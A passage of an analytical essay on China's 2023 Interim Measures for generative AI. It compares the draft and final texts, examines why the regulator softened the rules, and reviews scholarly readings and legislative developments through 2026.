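The argument also gives little guidance when the two aims conflict. Zhi wanted data to flow more freely, but with strict limits on how companies collect, use, store and transmit personal information. These demands conflict when a company hopes to train a model on patients' conversations with doctors. If safety is a floor, the limits take priority until that floor is met, and the main dispute is over how high to set it. In China that is partly a political decision, because 安全, the word for safety, also covers the security of the state.

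Zhi briefly assessed the 2023 rules alongside those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, writing that these departmental rules had "promptly solved" (及时解决) new and prominent problems. This sounds too generous, because Zhi also lists data flows, the fit between AI and intellectual property law, and the division of liability as unfinished business. The Interim Measures address all three issues for generative AI.

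Zhi made no known comparison with the European Union or the United States. The third premise could be used to criticize the EU's AI Act, a single law for many industries, but Zhi said only that China must choose a path that suits its own conditions.

Zhi was more specific about inclusive and prudent regulation, which in 2026 meant regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for error. A sandbox lets a company test a product under official supervision with some rules relaxed. Tolerance for error usually means that an honest mistake should not be punished heavily if it is corrected quickly. The Interim Measures adopt the phrase "inclusive and prudent" but create neither mechanism. Article 16 instead requires the departments to develop methods of supervision that suit innovation and to write graded rules or guidelines, so a small company has only the phrase to cite if an official takes a harder line.

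### What changed between April and July

The content, data and assessment duties were all lighter in the final text than in the draft. The table shows the other changes that affected the balance between development and safety, based on Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft and the final text from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Point | Draft (April 2023) | Interim Measures (July 2023) |
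|---|---|---|
| Aims | Healthy development and standardised use | The same, plus national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations |
| Legal basis | Three statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information | The same three, plus the Science and Technology Progress Law |
| Guiding principle | None | Equal weight for development and security; inclusive, prudent and graded supervision |
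| Support for industry | Innovation in basic technology such as algorithms and frameworks | Adds chips, shared computing power and public training data |
| Heaviest penalty where no statute applies | Suspension or termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other departments |

The changes to Article 1 supported both development and safety. It now cited the Science and Technology Progress Law, which exists to promote research, and this gave the rules a purpose beyond control. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) treated the citation as a sign that decision-makers wanted balance. But Article 1 also gained national security as an express aim, which the draft's opening did not mention.

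The new clauses in Articles 5 and 6 expand on the draft's promise of state support for technology. They encourage the use of generative AI in every industry, cooperation between companies and universities, and the orderly opening of government data for training. Chips were a pressing subject because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. None of these clauses has a budget or a deadline, and a start-up could not sue for computing power. Their main audience is probably ministries and local governments with money to spend.

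Some of those ministries issued the rules jointly with the CAC. The departments for economic planning, science and industry have a mandate to promote growth, which the CAC does not. But the police ministry also signed, and the order does not show which department asked for which provisions.

PwC interpreted the lighter penalties as a preference for guiding companies to correct themselves before punishing them. The fine was a small part of that. Its maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) was trivial for a large technology company, and was also the most that a departmental rule could normally impose. Under Article 21, officials must still apply the statutes first, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover. The lighter penalties therefore matter only for breaches that no statute covers, such as doing too little to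 improve a model's accuracy. Even for those breaches, officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, which could cost the company far more than 100,000 yuan.

The word "interim" (暂行) was new in the title. It meant that companies should expect revision, but the Measures have no expiry date, and the CAC was still publishing lists of services filed under them in late 2026.

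The CAC deleted a clause that made providers collect users' real identities, but this relaxed the requirements less than it seemed to, because the deep synthesis rules still required providers to verify who their users were. Jia and Wang concluded from the deletion that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously.

### Why did the CAC soften the rules?

The CAC's own account starts with the Politburo meeting of 28 April 2023, which called for AI innovation. The meeting took place 17 days after the draft came out and 25 days before the CAC approved the revised measures. This timing makes the meeting a plausible cause of the revisions, although a Chinese regulator would probably cite the leadership whatever its actual reasons were.

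Lawyers gave more credit to the public consultation. Duan and colleagues attributed the exemption for research and internal use to public comments. Their firm, Han Kun, had published suggestions on the draft in the spring. PwC also thought the CAC had taken the feedback into account. The changes match the practical complaints expected from companies, but neither account identifies which comments persuaded the CAC or who sent them.

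Some of those people may have worked for technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that companies had influenced the earlier deep synthesis rules, persuading regulators to avoid a more ominous term for the technology. It also found that after a 2020 magazine article described how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger, public anger led within a year to provisions on worker scheduling in the rules on recommendation algorithms. Chinese regulators therefore do respond to outsiders, but there is no comparable account of who lobbied over the generative AI rules, so industry pressure is likely but unproven.

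Jia and Wang relate the change to economic policy. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July 2023 and encouraged them, and the CAC published the softer rules the next day. The meeting came too late to explain the text, because the order issuing the Measures is dated 10 July. Both events could still reflect an earlier decision to support technology companies.

Rivalry with the United States is the least satisfactory explanation for a change within three months. When the CAC published the draft, Jane Cai was already reporting China's high hopes for AI in that competition in *AI developers must ‘learn to dance with shackles on’*. If rivalry alone made the CAC lenient, the draft should have been lenient too. Rivalry may explain why the leadership intervened, and it is the most natural explanation for the clause on chips.

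The Politburo meeting and the consultation are the explanations that fit together best. Comments from the consultation could have shown the CAC what to change, and the meeting gave it a strong reason to make those changes.

### How outside scholars read the balance

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the attention to the restrictive side of China's rules has obscured how they help industry. In Zhang's account, laws such as the Interim Measures have "expressive powers", in that they signal to companies what the state wants and help ministries, local governments and businesses coordinate. They offer the Chinese public little protection. This strategic leniency may help Chinese companies compete with European and American ones, but it risks accidents that regulators are not ready for.

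The promotion clauses are good evidence for the claim about signalling, since they have almost no other function. The claim about weak protection is also persuasive for ordinary harms, because Article 18 lets users report a provider to the authorities but the Measures give an injured person no compensation. The rules on political content are hard to call lenient, however, because the ban stayed broad.

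Zhi's view overlaps with this more than might be expected from a supporter of the rules. Zhi wanted better remedies for people whose rights AI infringes, which implies that the existing ones fall short. But Zhi also believed institutional barriers were still holding AI back and asked for more tolerance of error, whereas Angela Zhang worries that tolerance has already gone dangerously far. Zhi would presumably answer that China has begun to build a risk-control system for the whole AI supply chain, but the interview contains no evidence of how well that system works.

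Kawashima, who wrote for a Japanese government research institute, saw the draft as an attempt to get ahead of the technology, which makes the sharp turn in July more striking. Kawashima also noted that the United States withdrew proposals from two sets of international trade talks in autumn 2023 to keep its freedom to regulate AI and related matters at home. It is therefore too simple to say that a heavily regulated China began to copy a permissive America in 2023.

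Zhi shared the preference for innovation that Kawashima found in the final text, but described Chinese AI law as a steady accumulation of small rules, each improved with experience. That would make the July revision routine. Kawashima's description fits the events of 2023 better, because the research exemption, the promotion clauses and the new list of signatories are a lot to change in the three months after a first draft.

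A third group of readers saw caution in both versions. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* described control as the primary purpose of the final rules, and the revisions as a sign that Beijing also understood the need for space. The best evidence of caution is content producer responsibility, which holds companies responsible for banned output even if they tried to prevent it. A government that cared only about growth would hardly impose that rule. Still, the caution did not stop the industry's growth. Asia Society found that the number of generative algorithms on the CAC's register rose more than tenfold after April 2023, and 16 of them were large language models from Chinese providers.

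Zhi came closest to this reading when insisting on "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the official term for preparing for the worst outcome and not letting standards fall below a minimum. But Zhi also wanted the law to separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. Depending on how lawmakers divided them, that could relieve providers of some of the burden that makes the 2023 rules look cautious.

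### The balance in law since 2023

The principle has since entered statute through an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment added Article 20, under which the state supports AI research, training data and computing power while strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is close to a short version of the Interim Measures' opening chapter. Zhi said the amendment gave a solid legal basis for healthy development and for technology that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* is more reserved, noting that the article sets no detailed compliance duties and matters because it gives later rules a statutory basis. That seems the better assessment, since companies cannot learn from Article 20 what they have to do differently.

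A general AI law has taken longer than expected. The government announced the project in June 2023, and The China Project reported at the time that a first draft was likely in late 2024. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500 no official draft had appeared. On 11 May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. In a less definite plan published the same day, the legislature called for research and drafting to proceed quickly but said the timing of any debate would depend on circumstances.

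Zhi supported a general law in principle but did not say it was time to pass one. Zhi thought the decision should depend on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work in practice, but did not explain how to tell when they understand enough. Because AI changes every few months, the need to understand how it develops could justify waiting indefinitely.

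Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, made a similar case in April 2026. Zhang argued that small, fast and targeted rules keep pace with the technology and are a step toward a more comprehensive framework. Dai Xin put more weight on the framework itself. In the interview with Zhi, Dai said legislation should focus on identifying the social values that everyone in the industry must consider, and on settling who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

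AI-related court cases may push China to legislate sooner. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, reported that the growing number of disputes had strengthened demands for a comprehensive legal framework. Zhi instead saw such cases as a source of experience that lawmakers could draw on before writing a national law. Under that approach, people with a dispute in court today would have to rely on existing rules.
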